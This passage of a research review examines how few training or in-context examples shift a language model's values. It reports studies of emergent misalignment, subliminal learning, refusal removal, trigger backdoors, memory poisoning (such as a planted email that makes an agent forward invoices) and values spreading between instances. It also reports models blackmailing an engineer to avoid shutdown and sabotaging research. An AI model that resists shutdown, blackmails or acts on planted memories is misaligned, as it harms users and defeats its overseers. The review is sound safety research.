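If selection were as easy as in the arithmetic above, five examples would be enough. Experiments on emergent misalignment have needed far more. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. Misalignment appeared once 1,500 examples (25%) were bad for health advice, or 4,500 (75%) for code. Because the total was fixed, we can't tell whether the number of bad examples or their share mattered. The feature for dubious characters was already more active at 300 bad examples (5%), when the misalignment score was still zero, so a developer who looked only at the model's answers would have missed the change.

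Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models at intervals while training them on 5,400 examples of insecure code. The models completed neutral sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model trained on secure code ended the friendship, while its insecure counterpart fetched a gun. The number of examples each model had seen at its last safe test, worked out from batches of 128, was:

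| Model | Weights | Examples seen at last safe test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 1,024 in both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1,536 and 3,072 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 3,584 (one run affected) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 4,096 (one run affected) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 4,608 (one run affected) |

Among the models already trained as assistants, the larger ones changed after fewer examples. Size can't be the only factor, because the version of DeepSeek without assistant training needed the most examples. Some of the trend may also come from the test, since a large effect is easier to detect early.

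On average, these models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last safe test, so Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early. This would be harder with a more sample-efficient learner. If it needed a tenth as many examples for everything, DeepSeek's 1,024 examples would become about 100, which is less than one batch, and the developer would have to use smaller batches to have any chance of stopping in time.

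There is some reason to expect more sample-efficient models to need fewer bad examples to become misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that misalignment mostly rises as the loss on the training data falls. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried reached a low loss while keeping the model much better aligned. If misalignment depends on how well the model has learned the bad data, a model that learns the data from fewer examples should also become misaligned with fewer.

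Researchers have not established the minimum number of examples needed to change a model's values. Far fewer can be enough when the examples show the trait they are meant to teach. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that about 20 examples made test models flatter their users, though teaching models to cheat on graded tasks took about 1,000. An ideal reasoner would need only a handful of examples, while today's models can need a thousand or more, which suggests that a better learning method could greatly reduce the number.

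Results conflict on whether larger models become more misaligned. Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Across all their models, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, and on medical advice it was 0.90. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear link with size. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation depends heavily on a few very large models, so it could easily fail to appear in a study without them.

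A third experiment connects model size to learning from few examples. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 models to answer harmful requests the way they did when the word "Excellent" was added to the input. Compliance rose more in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at in-context learning, so the added word shifts their answers further and training has a larger shift to reproduce. However, the smaller models complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise.

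### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The harmful examples described so far were visibly wrong or odd, but the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used were not. The lists contained no German, yet they could make a model answer in German through an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on 10,000 of these lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, and misalignment could spread in the same way.

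The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount $\Delta_T$, and let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes with each weight. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One training step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's output moves the student's weights by

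$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and usually moves closer, even if the input is only a list of numbers. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from different weights, because it has a different $J$.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also in a Qwen model with seven billion weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to tell whether LoRA also explains the effect in the GPT models.

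The need for a shared starting point is a serious obstacle for an outside attacker, unless the target is an open model that anyone can download. A developer that fine-tunes a model on text from its sibling models already meets this condition, and could pass on a flaw that no filter for bad content would find. Text from an older model should be safer for a successor pretrained from scratch. It is less clear how greater sample efficiency would change this risk. A learner that extracts more from every example might pick up the trait from a few hundred lists, but one that is good at ignoring irrelevant detail might not pick it up at all.

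### How refusals weaken and recover

The tendency to refuse harmful requests seems to be one of the easiest dispositions to change. In 2024, Qi and colleagues compromised an aligned GPT model by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, shown five times each. Harmless data can weaken refusals too. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion weights to summarise conversations, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 30.9%.

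They then found that a single example could repair the damage. The example was one harmful request with a polite refusal, and the models trained on it ten times. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Model | At the start | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
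| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked on a backdoor that made the models comply only when a trigger was present. Llama's compliance with the trigger fell from 92.7% to zero, even though the safety example did not contain the trigger. GPT-4.1, which the team had fine-tuned on database queries, went from 12.4% to zero with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's service accepts.

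According to Zhang, He and colleagues, this happens because training on a refusal moves the weights along only a few directions, which are nearly opposite to the ones that harmful examples push along. An algorithm chose the example from 256 candidates, so an arbitrary refusal might not work as well.

All three models in the table ended up refusing more than they had at the start, so the example seems to have increased a general tendency to refuse rather than just restoring their original behaviour. Their scores on mathematics, coding and summaries hardly changed, but those tests contain few requests that an overcautious model might wrongly refuse. Refusing is also a simple behaviour that can begin in a model's first few words. Bringing refusals back with one example is therefore weak evidence that one example could make a model honest.

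Removing a model's refusals and restoring them both take few examples, so much depends on who trains the model last. Even if a developer restores refusals after a customer's fine-tuning, a customer who fine-tunes the model after the developer's final check can easily remove them.

### Instilling and repairing values

Emergent misalignment also seems to take fewer examples to repair than to cause. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 to 140 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

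Some fast repairs may be illusory. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of aligned examples initially appeared to erase misalignment almost immediately. The researchers traced most of this effect to the length of the answers in the training data. When they equalized the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Developers measuring a repair should therefore match the length and format of the good and bad examples.

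Training good values that hold in new situations takes more examples. Anthropic had found that, in fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to correct this. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

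The researchers got the same result with 3 million tokens of a different kind of data, instead of 85 million. The new data consisted of conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faces a dilemma, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. If these conversations were as long as the earlier transcripts, there were about 1,000 of them. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

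Training on the advice data also gave the best results on a broader test of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas close to the narrower test did not have this benefit, and it made a low score on that test weaker evidence of good behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

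Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. A similar method worked less well for OpenAI. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse on closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good AIs or bad ones. This is discouraging for developers, and it should also discourage attackers who plan to publish stories about evil AIs.

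Anthropic's own researchers don't regard the problem as solved. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, because a thousand good conversations may be enough but identifying them took a great deal of experimenting. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets, several of which barely worked, and reported what set the best ones apart.

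There is an argument that a more sample-efficient learner must do better. The fewer examples a learner gets, the larger the gaps between them, and it only counts as efficient if it fills those gaps correctly. A model that could work out from 20 conversations what its developer means by honesty, and apply that meaning to tax returns and laboratory reports, would be both efficient and well aligned.

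Researchers measure sample efficiency on tasks with known answers. A model can be excellent at working out a sorting rule from three examples and still extend "write insecure code" to "harm people". In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, the largest models generalised the most from insecure code, though nobody intended that result. Even a perfect learner would recover only the intent behind its examples, so it would learn an attacker's intent from examples the attacker wrote.

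Developers may be able to influence what a model learns from its examples. Before any alignment fine-tuning, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave. Two models trained on different specifications had different values after identical fine-tuning. If this result holds up, explaining the principles first could make later examples more effective, and a sample-efficient learner would benefit most. An attacker who could insert documents into that earlier stage of training could use the same method.

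### How to tell a changed value from a changed style

Many results in this field depend on a second model to score answers, and a low score can have several causes. *Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, fine-tuned models on harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. The rate was 4.5% after training on crude humour, and another team had reported 4.0% after training on insecure code. A rate of around 5% is therefore weak evidence about a model's values unless researchers have also measured the same model's rate after harmless training.

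As a matched control, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, for 12 of their 13 datasets. They tested eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination, using 3,202 test items in all. They removed items on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned just for giving more bad medical advice. They also scored ability and coherence separately, which helped them spot models that had merely become confused. Models with nearly the same overall rates of misbehaviour misbehaved in quite different ways, which a single score would have hidden.

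The tests should also leave out anything that resembles the training data. Clarke and colleagues trained one model to cheat on tasks under an unusual instruction. With that instruction present, 15.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, but with an ordinary instruction the rate was the same as before training. A test that used only one of the two instructions would have missed this difference. In-context learning can also make a model misbehave for the length of a conversation, so each test should start a new conversation.

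Suppose a shopping assistant has been trained on 200 conversations that praise expensive printers. To test whether it now puts sellers' interests ahead of buyers', its developer could ask it plainly worded questions about mattresses and pension plans, without mentioning printers. A second copy, trained on 200 equally enthusiastic conversations that recommend the best value, would show how much of any change is only a more enthusiastic tone. If the first copy also recommends expensive mattresses, the developer should give it a test budget and see what it buys.

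A model's actions have to be tested separately because it can describe values it doesn't act on. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked for their own views. Reading a model's reasoning helps less than it used to because, according to Lindsey, newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

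Chance affects these results, as it does backdoor results, so developers should repeat the whole experiment with different random seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B twice on the same 5,400 examples, and it became clearly misaligned in only one of the runs. Domingues and colleagues used only one seed for each model and dataset, so some of the differences they found between models may also be due to chance.

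## What persists from a single conversation

Fine-tuning a model into broad misbehaviour has usually taken hundreds or thousands of bad examples, but similar models can pick up a new notation from one or two examples in their input. This in-context learning is the closest thing today to a highly sample-efficient learner, so it gives some idea of how such a learner might respond to bad examples. Its effects normally end with the conversation, but developers keep adding ways to make them last longer.

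### How in-context learning works

When a model processes a token, parts of it called attention heads pull in information from earlier tokens. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described a simple kind, the induction head. If "HP" followed "Brand:" earlier in the input, the next time "Brand:" appears, an induction head makes "HP" more probable. One example is enough because the head only has to find that example and copy "HP" from it.

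Attention can also do something close to training. Suppose the input contains pairs of numerical inputs and answers, $(x_i, y_i)$, and the model has to predict the answer for a new $x$. Take a linear rule whose weights $W$ all start at zero. One ordinary training step of size $\eta$ sets $W = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$, so the prediction is

$$\hat y = Wx = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x)$$

A simplified attention layer can exactly compute a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. From this, von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that in-context learning may amount to fitting a small temporary model. That model exists only in the activity produced by the current input, so it disappears when that input is removed.

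Xie and colleagues offer another account, in which the model infers what kind of text it has been given and produces more of the same kind. This account is compatible with the first and resembles the idea that fine-tuning selects a character the model has already learned.

In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Samuel Knoche judges that in-context learning is often about as efficient as human learning. Larger models also seem more likely to let examples override what they learned in pretraining, since Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that they were better at following examples with deliberately reversed labels. This tendency helps a user with unusual requirements but could also help an attacker.

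### What a few bad examples do to values

In late 2025 Afonin and colleagues reported that bad examples from one narrow subject in a model's input could cause misaligned answers on unrelated subjects, without changing its weights. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested what the effect depends on. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice, followed by one of 64 test questions. The advice appeared either as answers an assistant had given or as documents to consult.

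The assistant version produced 30.0 percentage points more misaligned answers. The difference was 31.6 points with reckless advice about extreme sports. When the advice appeared as documents, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The difference was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. For example, when someone felt isolated after moving abroad, the model advised them to cut off their existing social support.

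With financial advice, the effect was strongest at two to eight examples and weakened in longer inputs, as the model began to refuse. In Schreiber and Goldstein's fine-tuning experiments, the most easily misaligned model still passed its test after 1,024 examples. The two experiments used different models and questions, but a difference of more than a hundredfold suggests that learning in context can take far fewer examples than fine-tuning.

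The harmful text led to misaligned answers only when the input prompted the model to continue it. With harmful financial documents, an instruction to keep the same style and attitude raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 68.0%. The same kind of instruction had no such effect with harmless documents. The apparent source of the text also affected some models. Under that instruction, xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the financial advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but less than 2% of the time when it came from a software tool.

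GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show the effect. All three are capable in-context learners, so a model can learn a pattern from a few examples without adopting it. Even Gemini became much safer when the developer's instructions labelled the examples as untrusted evidence. In four tests, its share of misaligned responses fell from between 40% and 56% to zero. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around that label.

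### What long conversations do

Models can also drift without any bad examples. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a Llama 2 model drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal activity of three open models that tracks how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant character. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The further a model moved, the more likely it was to answer a harmful request, although the correlation was moderate.

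The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, so ordinary questions could return the model to its usual range. A Qwen model playing an insider trader returned to that range after several requests for explanations, and then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

Some drift changes only a model's manner. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the history of a real coding session with 1,242 user turns, cut off at various points, and asked them about themselves. A model that would normally deny having preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of the models scored at least 0.3 lower after the coding history than after meaningless text of the same length.

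This drift appeared early and did not keep growing. Its size is uncertain, because the AI judges disagreed even about the direction of the average change when the team extended the test to 57 sessions. One short reminder largely restored the usual manner. A stated fondness for Python is weak evidence of changed values.

Changes in moral and political answers are more relevant. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and safety, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the models had to choose an action instead of stating a view, both changed about 40% of the time. Reading long texts had a smaller effect, changing 27.2% of Grok 4's political answers and 13.5% of GPT-5's. These figures measure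 how easily the answers change, not how much worse they become, because being persuaded by a good argument isn't a fault.

For systems with memory, the most troubling results come from agents that inherit another agent's history. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) found that every agent it tested drifted from its assigned goal under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The agents ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to put the environment first. Nearly all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps.

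The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued its drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason first, usually identified the correct goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. A model that resists direct pressure can still copy the behaviour recorded in a transcript, and a memory system might carry a saved transcript into the next session.

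### How a session outlives itself

There are five main routes from one session to later ones.

| Route | Who can write to it | How long it lasts | Whether a person can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary carried forward | The model, using anything in the session | Until the task ends or a later summary drops it | Usually |
| Memory or instruction file | The user, the model and anyone else with editing rights | Until somebody changes or deletes it | Yes |
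| Memory bank searched on request | Memory software, using messages, tool results and web pages | Until deletion, though searches may stop finding it | Yes, if it holds text |
| Notes shared among agents | Every agent with access | As long as the shared store does | Yes, if they are text |
| Weights | Whoever runs the training, using data from others | Until later training or a return to older weights removes it | No |

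The second column understates the attacker's reach. A stranger who cannot edit the memory may still be able to get a model that can edit it to read a web page or email. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user wants all invoices forwarded to a certain address. If an agent without memory believes the email, it leaks one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the instruction as the user's own preference and leak every later invoice as well.

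Summaries make this worse if they keep a claim but drop its source. They also don't reliably remove drift. Ding, Yu and colleagues examined 169 points at which a coding agent had replaced its history with a summary, and found that the average drift barely changed.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an entry in a memory bank can become inaccessible without anyone deleting it, because newer entries match the requests better. The right request may still retrieve it. Some systems store the model's internal activity instead of text, which makes the contents hard to inspect or edit. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) add that a poisoned entry can become active long after the attacker's session has ended, so checking the current input won't catch it.

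### How often a planted memory works

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) divides an attack into writing, retrieval and use. The system must save the entry, find it in a later session and act on it. Let $w$ be the chance that it saves the entry, $r$ the share of later sessions in which it retrieves a saved entry, and $u$ the share of those in which it acts on it. The expected number of affected sessions out of $N$ is then

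$$N \times w \times r \times u$$

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures the last two steps together, as the share of saved entries that influence a later session. Multiplying that by the share of attempts that get an entry saved gives the share of attempts that work from start to finish. Attempts to get an entry saved usually succeeded against leading assistants. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports success in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT 5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6.

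The success of the complete attack in *Hidden in Memory* depended heavily on how close the later request was to the entry's purpose. For entries meant to change a model's answers, the attack succeeded 41% to 74% of the time on close requests and at most 1% of the time on distant ones. For entries meant to make an agent take some action, it succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on close requests and at most 5% of the time on distant ones. The systems retrieved these action entries for 94% to 98% of close requests and 13% to 18% of distant ones.

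Adding harmless entries to a memory bank gave little protection against a planted one. In *MemPoison* (2026), a single planted entry remained easy to retrieve as the number of harmless entries rose from 1,000 to 7,000, even though its share of the bank fell by a factor of seven. A memory bank returns only the few entries that best match a request, so thousands of entries about other subjects don't stop it from returning a planted entry that matches. One entry can therefore be enough to poison a bank of any size.

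A model does not always act on a planted entry that it retrieves. In the tests of agent actions in *Hidden in Memory*, Claude was the least susceptible model, and it used the planted entry for 60% of closely related requests. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on 155 series of tasks, each lasting 3 to 60 sessions and containing one poisoned tool result. All five systems were vulnerable, but the effect on later behaviour varied substantially between them. Tailoring the poison to a memory system raised the attack's success by about 2–31%.

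An agent that acts on a planted entry may also save a record of what it did, and that record can mislead it again. Deleting the original entry leaves that record in place.

### Why the route matters

Suppose someone plants a false note that one brand of printer never jams, and the assistant then holds 5,000 sessions. If it retrieves the note in 2% of them, the note reaches 100 sessions. If it acts on the note in 15% of those, 15 sessions are affected. A more sample-efficient learner might be convinced by a single note, which could raise the number of affected sessions from 15 to all 100. The number could not go higher unless the assistant also retrieved the note more often.

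If the developer writes the same lesson into the weights, it is present in all 5,000 sessions. This makes little difference for a narrow claim about printers, since few of the other sessions concern printers. It matters much more for a broad lesson such as "favour the seller". If that lesson came from a conversation about printers and was stored in a memory bank, it might never be retrieved when somebody asks about pensions, but in the weights it could change the advice on both.

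A memory file that loads at the start of every session also reaches all 5,000, even though no weights have changed. To judge how dangerous an entry is, a developer therefore needs to know how often the system will read it as well as how persuasive it is.

### Distilling context into weights

Developers can make the effect of a context permanent by training a model to behave as if the context were still there. They run the model with the context $c$ on many questions $x$ and record its probabilities for each next token. They then train a copy that gets only the questions to produce the same probabilities:

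$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid c,x)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta$ is the copy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. When $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ reaches zero, the copy behaves without the context exactly as the original did with the context.

Training a model on answers generated with a document in the context could change its weights lastingly, using as little text as in-context learning needs. A single document can shape the answers to thousands of questions, and each answer becomes a training example. Researchers used a form of this method in the Qwen3 experiment with the word "Excellent".

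The copy also starts from the same weights as the original, which subliminal learning requires. A developer who distils a session may therefore pass on traits that a reader could not find in the training text.

Other methods update weights as the model reads. Knoche describes Titans, a Google design with a memory module that adjusts its weights when the input is surprising. A planted claim that contradicts everything around it might well be surprising enough to change those weights substantially. In tests of a related design, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, they lost much of the first language after learning the second, but extra layers of adjustable memory restored nearly all of it. These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones.

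Keeping separate weights for each user is expensive, because companies save money by running many users' requests through one shared copy of the model. Knoche expects early uses to rely on updates that many users share. If so, what the model learns from one person's conversation could affect other users.

### Whether memories could change goals and spread

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that a new belief can change what a system in effect pursues, even if its stated goals stay the same. Goals guide action only through beliefs about what they apply to. A child who learns where meat comes from may become a vegetarian without acquiring a new concern for animals. Similarly, an assistant meant to be helpful and honest to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people, and save that conclusion. Its commitment would then cover those systems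 too, even though the wording hadn't changed.

Herd thinks such learning would be hard to block without also blocking useful lessons, such as where a company files its reports. The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on where the learning is stored. A conclusion about who counts as a person has little effect if it is stored in a memory bank and retrieved only in philosophical conversations. It would have more effect if it were in the weights or in a file that every session loads.

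If many instances of a model share a memory, such a conclusion could also spread between them. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that values which seek long-term influence are the most likely to spread, because they give an instance a reason to pass them on. A preference for tidy code gives an instance much less reason to recruit others. But an instance that objects to how its developer treats AI systems might leave a note urging later instances to act on that objection, and some of them might agree and write more notes.

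Sample efficiency could affect whether an idea spreads from one session to others. In an invented example, a note reaches 100 sessions, 5% of them adopt its message, and one in ten of those writes a new note. Each note then produces half a new note on average, and the idea dies out. If a faster learner adopted the message in 15% of sessions, each note would produce 1.5 new ones and the idea would spread. This assumes that new notes reach sessions that earlier notes did not, which would not hold if they were all retrieved for the same few requests.

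Mallen calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear examples yet. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites reports of chatbot characters that persuade users to share prompts which recreate them, but these characters rely on people to pass the prompts on. An Alignment Forum commenter on Mallen's essay doubts that memory would create power-seeking values. The commenter argues that competition among text notes is probably a weaker force than reinforcement learning, so if training hasn't produced such values, ordinary use seems unlikely to. The commenter grants that this is less reassuring if the developer worked hard to prevent those values in training and did nothing afterwards.

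If memory consists of readable text and can only change the model's behavior to a limited degree from the version its developer tested, people can search for dangerous notes and delete them, or start again with an empty memory. This is an advantage over storing lessons in weights, and a good reason to keep new lessons in text for as long as possible.

Reviewing the notes works less well if there are too many for people to read. An AI reader could help, but Mallen warns that the AI might not report a note that has persuaded it. Notes can also carry meanings that aren't apparent from the text, and an agent can easily copy them elsewhere. Once a developer has distilled the notes into shared weights, deleting the notes no longer removes what the model learned from them.

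## How values shift when a system keeps learning in use

A developer normally ends a model's training with examples of honest and careful behaviour, tests the result and freezes the weights, so every conversation starts from the model that was tested. If a system keeps learning, that starting point changes. For example, a shopping assistant that has sold printers for six months begins each conversation with whatever it has learned in that time, and its developer may have seen very little of what it learned from.

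### What changes after release

Before release, a developer can choose training tasks with safety in mind, for instance by removing ones that reward cheating and adding examples of good conduct. After release, the tasks come from customers who want work done. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post, compares learning from these tasks to another stage of training, in which the objective changes to doing well at whatever job the system has.

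Safety training also stops being the last influence on the system, and later training can undo it, as the experiments on refusals showed. Filtering the pretraining data becomes less useful, since the system can study the missing material later. Filtering what the system learns in use would help, but an attacker could feed the system harmful examples one at a time. Today's fine-tuning services can screen more easily because they can inspect a customer's whole dataset at once.

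How far a system can drift depends on how much its updates can change it. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a system whose updates are unlimited and unreadable, though competition from open-source developers might push them to. The post also quotes Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can keep learning without limit, the way people have in inventing one new field after another. If they can, he thinks they will need changes to their weights, which are the hardest updates to inspect.

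### Jobs that reward bad habits

People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people who negotiate for a living often get better at manipulation. Some jobs could change an AI system in the same way. In the post's example, researchers trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use. The reward covered only homework, but experiments on emergent misalignment have shown that a bad habit learned in one narrow area can spread to others.

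Suppose a shopping assistant learns from its sales, and exaggeration raises the share of conversations that end in a sale from 10% to 12%. From sales alone, no learner could reliably detect that difference without nearly 4,000 conversations with exaggeration and as many without it. If exaggeration doubled the share to 20%, about 200 of each would be enough. A sample-efficient learner might need far fewer in both cases, because it could already suspect from its reading that exaggeration increases sales.

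*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes this kind of change in agents that learn from their own results. They follow the rules at first, but their behaviour shifts if breaking the rules keeps earning a higher reward. Other agents can then copy the successful strategy.

Not every job has such incentives, and the post expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make the assistant's character hard to override. Kutasov and colleagues' results give this some support, since the benefits of their training on Claude's constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the developer designed that reinforcement learning, and months of work for a customer who rewards exaggeration would be a harder test.

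### Reflection that reorganizes values

A system could also change its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo describes value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, someone with ordinary moral intuitions may become a utilitarian and care mainly about maximizing welfare. This can lead to conclusions that many people admire, such as concern for animals, or to horrifying ones, such as killing everyone to end suffering.

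This goes further than the change Herd described, in which a system keeps its goals but learns something new about what they apply to. If the shopping assistant starts with separate rules about respecting budgets, mentioning defects and not pressuring anyone, it might decide that all three serve customer satisfaction, and then stop mentioning defects that would only worry people.

The post lists several things that might prompt such reflection. Two goals may conflict, as honesty and helpfulness sometimes do. The developer may ask for it, as Anthropic does when it says in Claude's constitution that it hopes Claude will examine its values and endorse them. The system may face a situation where nobody has worked out what people want. It may also change its mind about what exists. For example, a model that values conscious welfare might come to believe that consciousness is an illusion. It could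 then keep the value anyway, attach it to something else, or decide that nothing matters.

A system with memory can keep its conclusions and share them with other instances, so one session of reflection might change its values more than thousands of ordinary conversations. Sample efficiency could make this more likely, because reflection can involve looking for a simple principle behind many cases, which is also a good way to learn from few examples.

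The case for value systematization rests mostly on analogies with people, and the post's writers acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them about what would trigger systematization. The writers argue that any capable agent must sometimes ask whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, but they are less sure that it would also question its highest goals. A delivery driver, for example, can keep rethinking a route without questioning whether the parcels should be delivered. The writers also think that reflection might never override good values if training instils them deeply enough.

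### A simple model of drift

A small calculation shows how sample efficiency could affect gradual drift. It is an illustration and not a result from the literature. Put one value on a scale, such as how far the assistant favours sellers over buyers, and set it to zero at release. Each example moves the value by a step $h$ times a signal, which varies between examples with mean $m$ and spread (standard deviation) $s$. If the examples are independent, then after $T$ of them

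$$\text{average shift} = hTm, \qquad \text{random spread} = hs\sqrt{T}$$

Let $m = 0.02$ and $s = 1$, so that the job favours sellers too slightly for anyone to notice in a single conversation.

| Learner | Step $h$ | Examples $T$ | Average shift | Random spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 0.01 | 10,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Faster, needing a tenth of the examples | 0.1 | 1,000 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Faster, with as many examples as the slower one | 0.1 | 10,000 | 20 | 10 |

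If the faster learner stops after 1,000 examples, its average shift is the same as the slower learner's, but the outcome is less predictable because each example counts ten times as much. If a shift beyond 5 is dangerous and outcomes follow a bell curve, the slower learner shifts that far about 0.1% of the time and the faster one about 17% of the time. A shopping assistant keeps meeting customers after it has learned its job, so the last row may be more realistic.

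An attacker can choose examples with a much stronger signal than usual. If each planted example has a signal of 3, the attacker needs 67 to shift the slower learner by 2, but only 7 to shift the faster one.

Real examples aren't independent, since one customer may send a hundred similar requests. If the examples come in runs of 100 that all push the same way, the random spread is ten times larger. But random drift partly cancels out when averaged across copies of a system that learn separately. With 25 copies of the faster learner after 1,000 examples each, the average shift would be uncertain by only about 0.6. An average shift of 2 would stand out, and would suggest that something in the job was pushing all the copies in the same direction.

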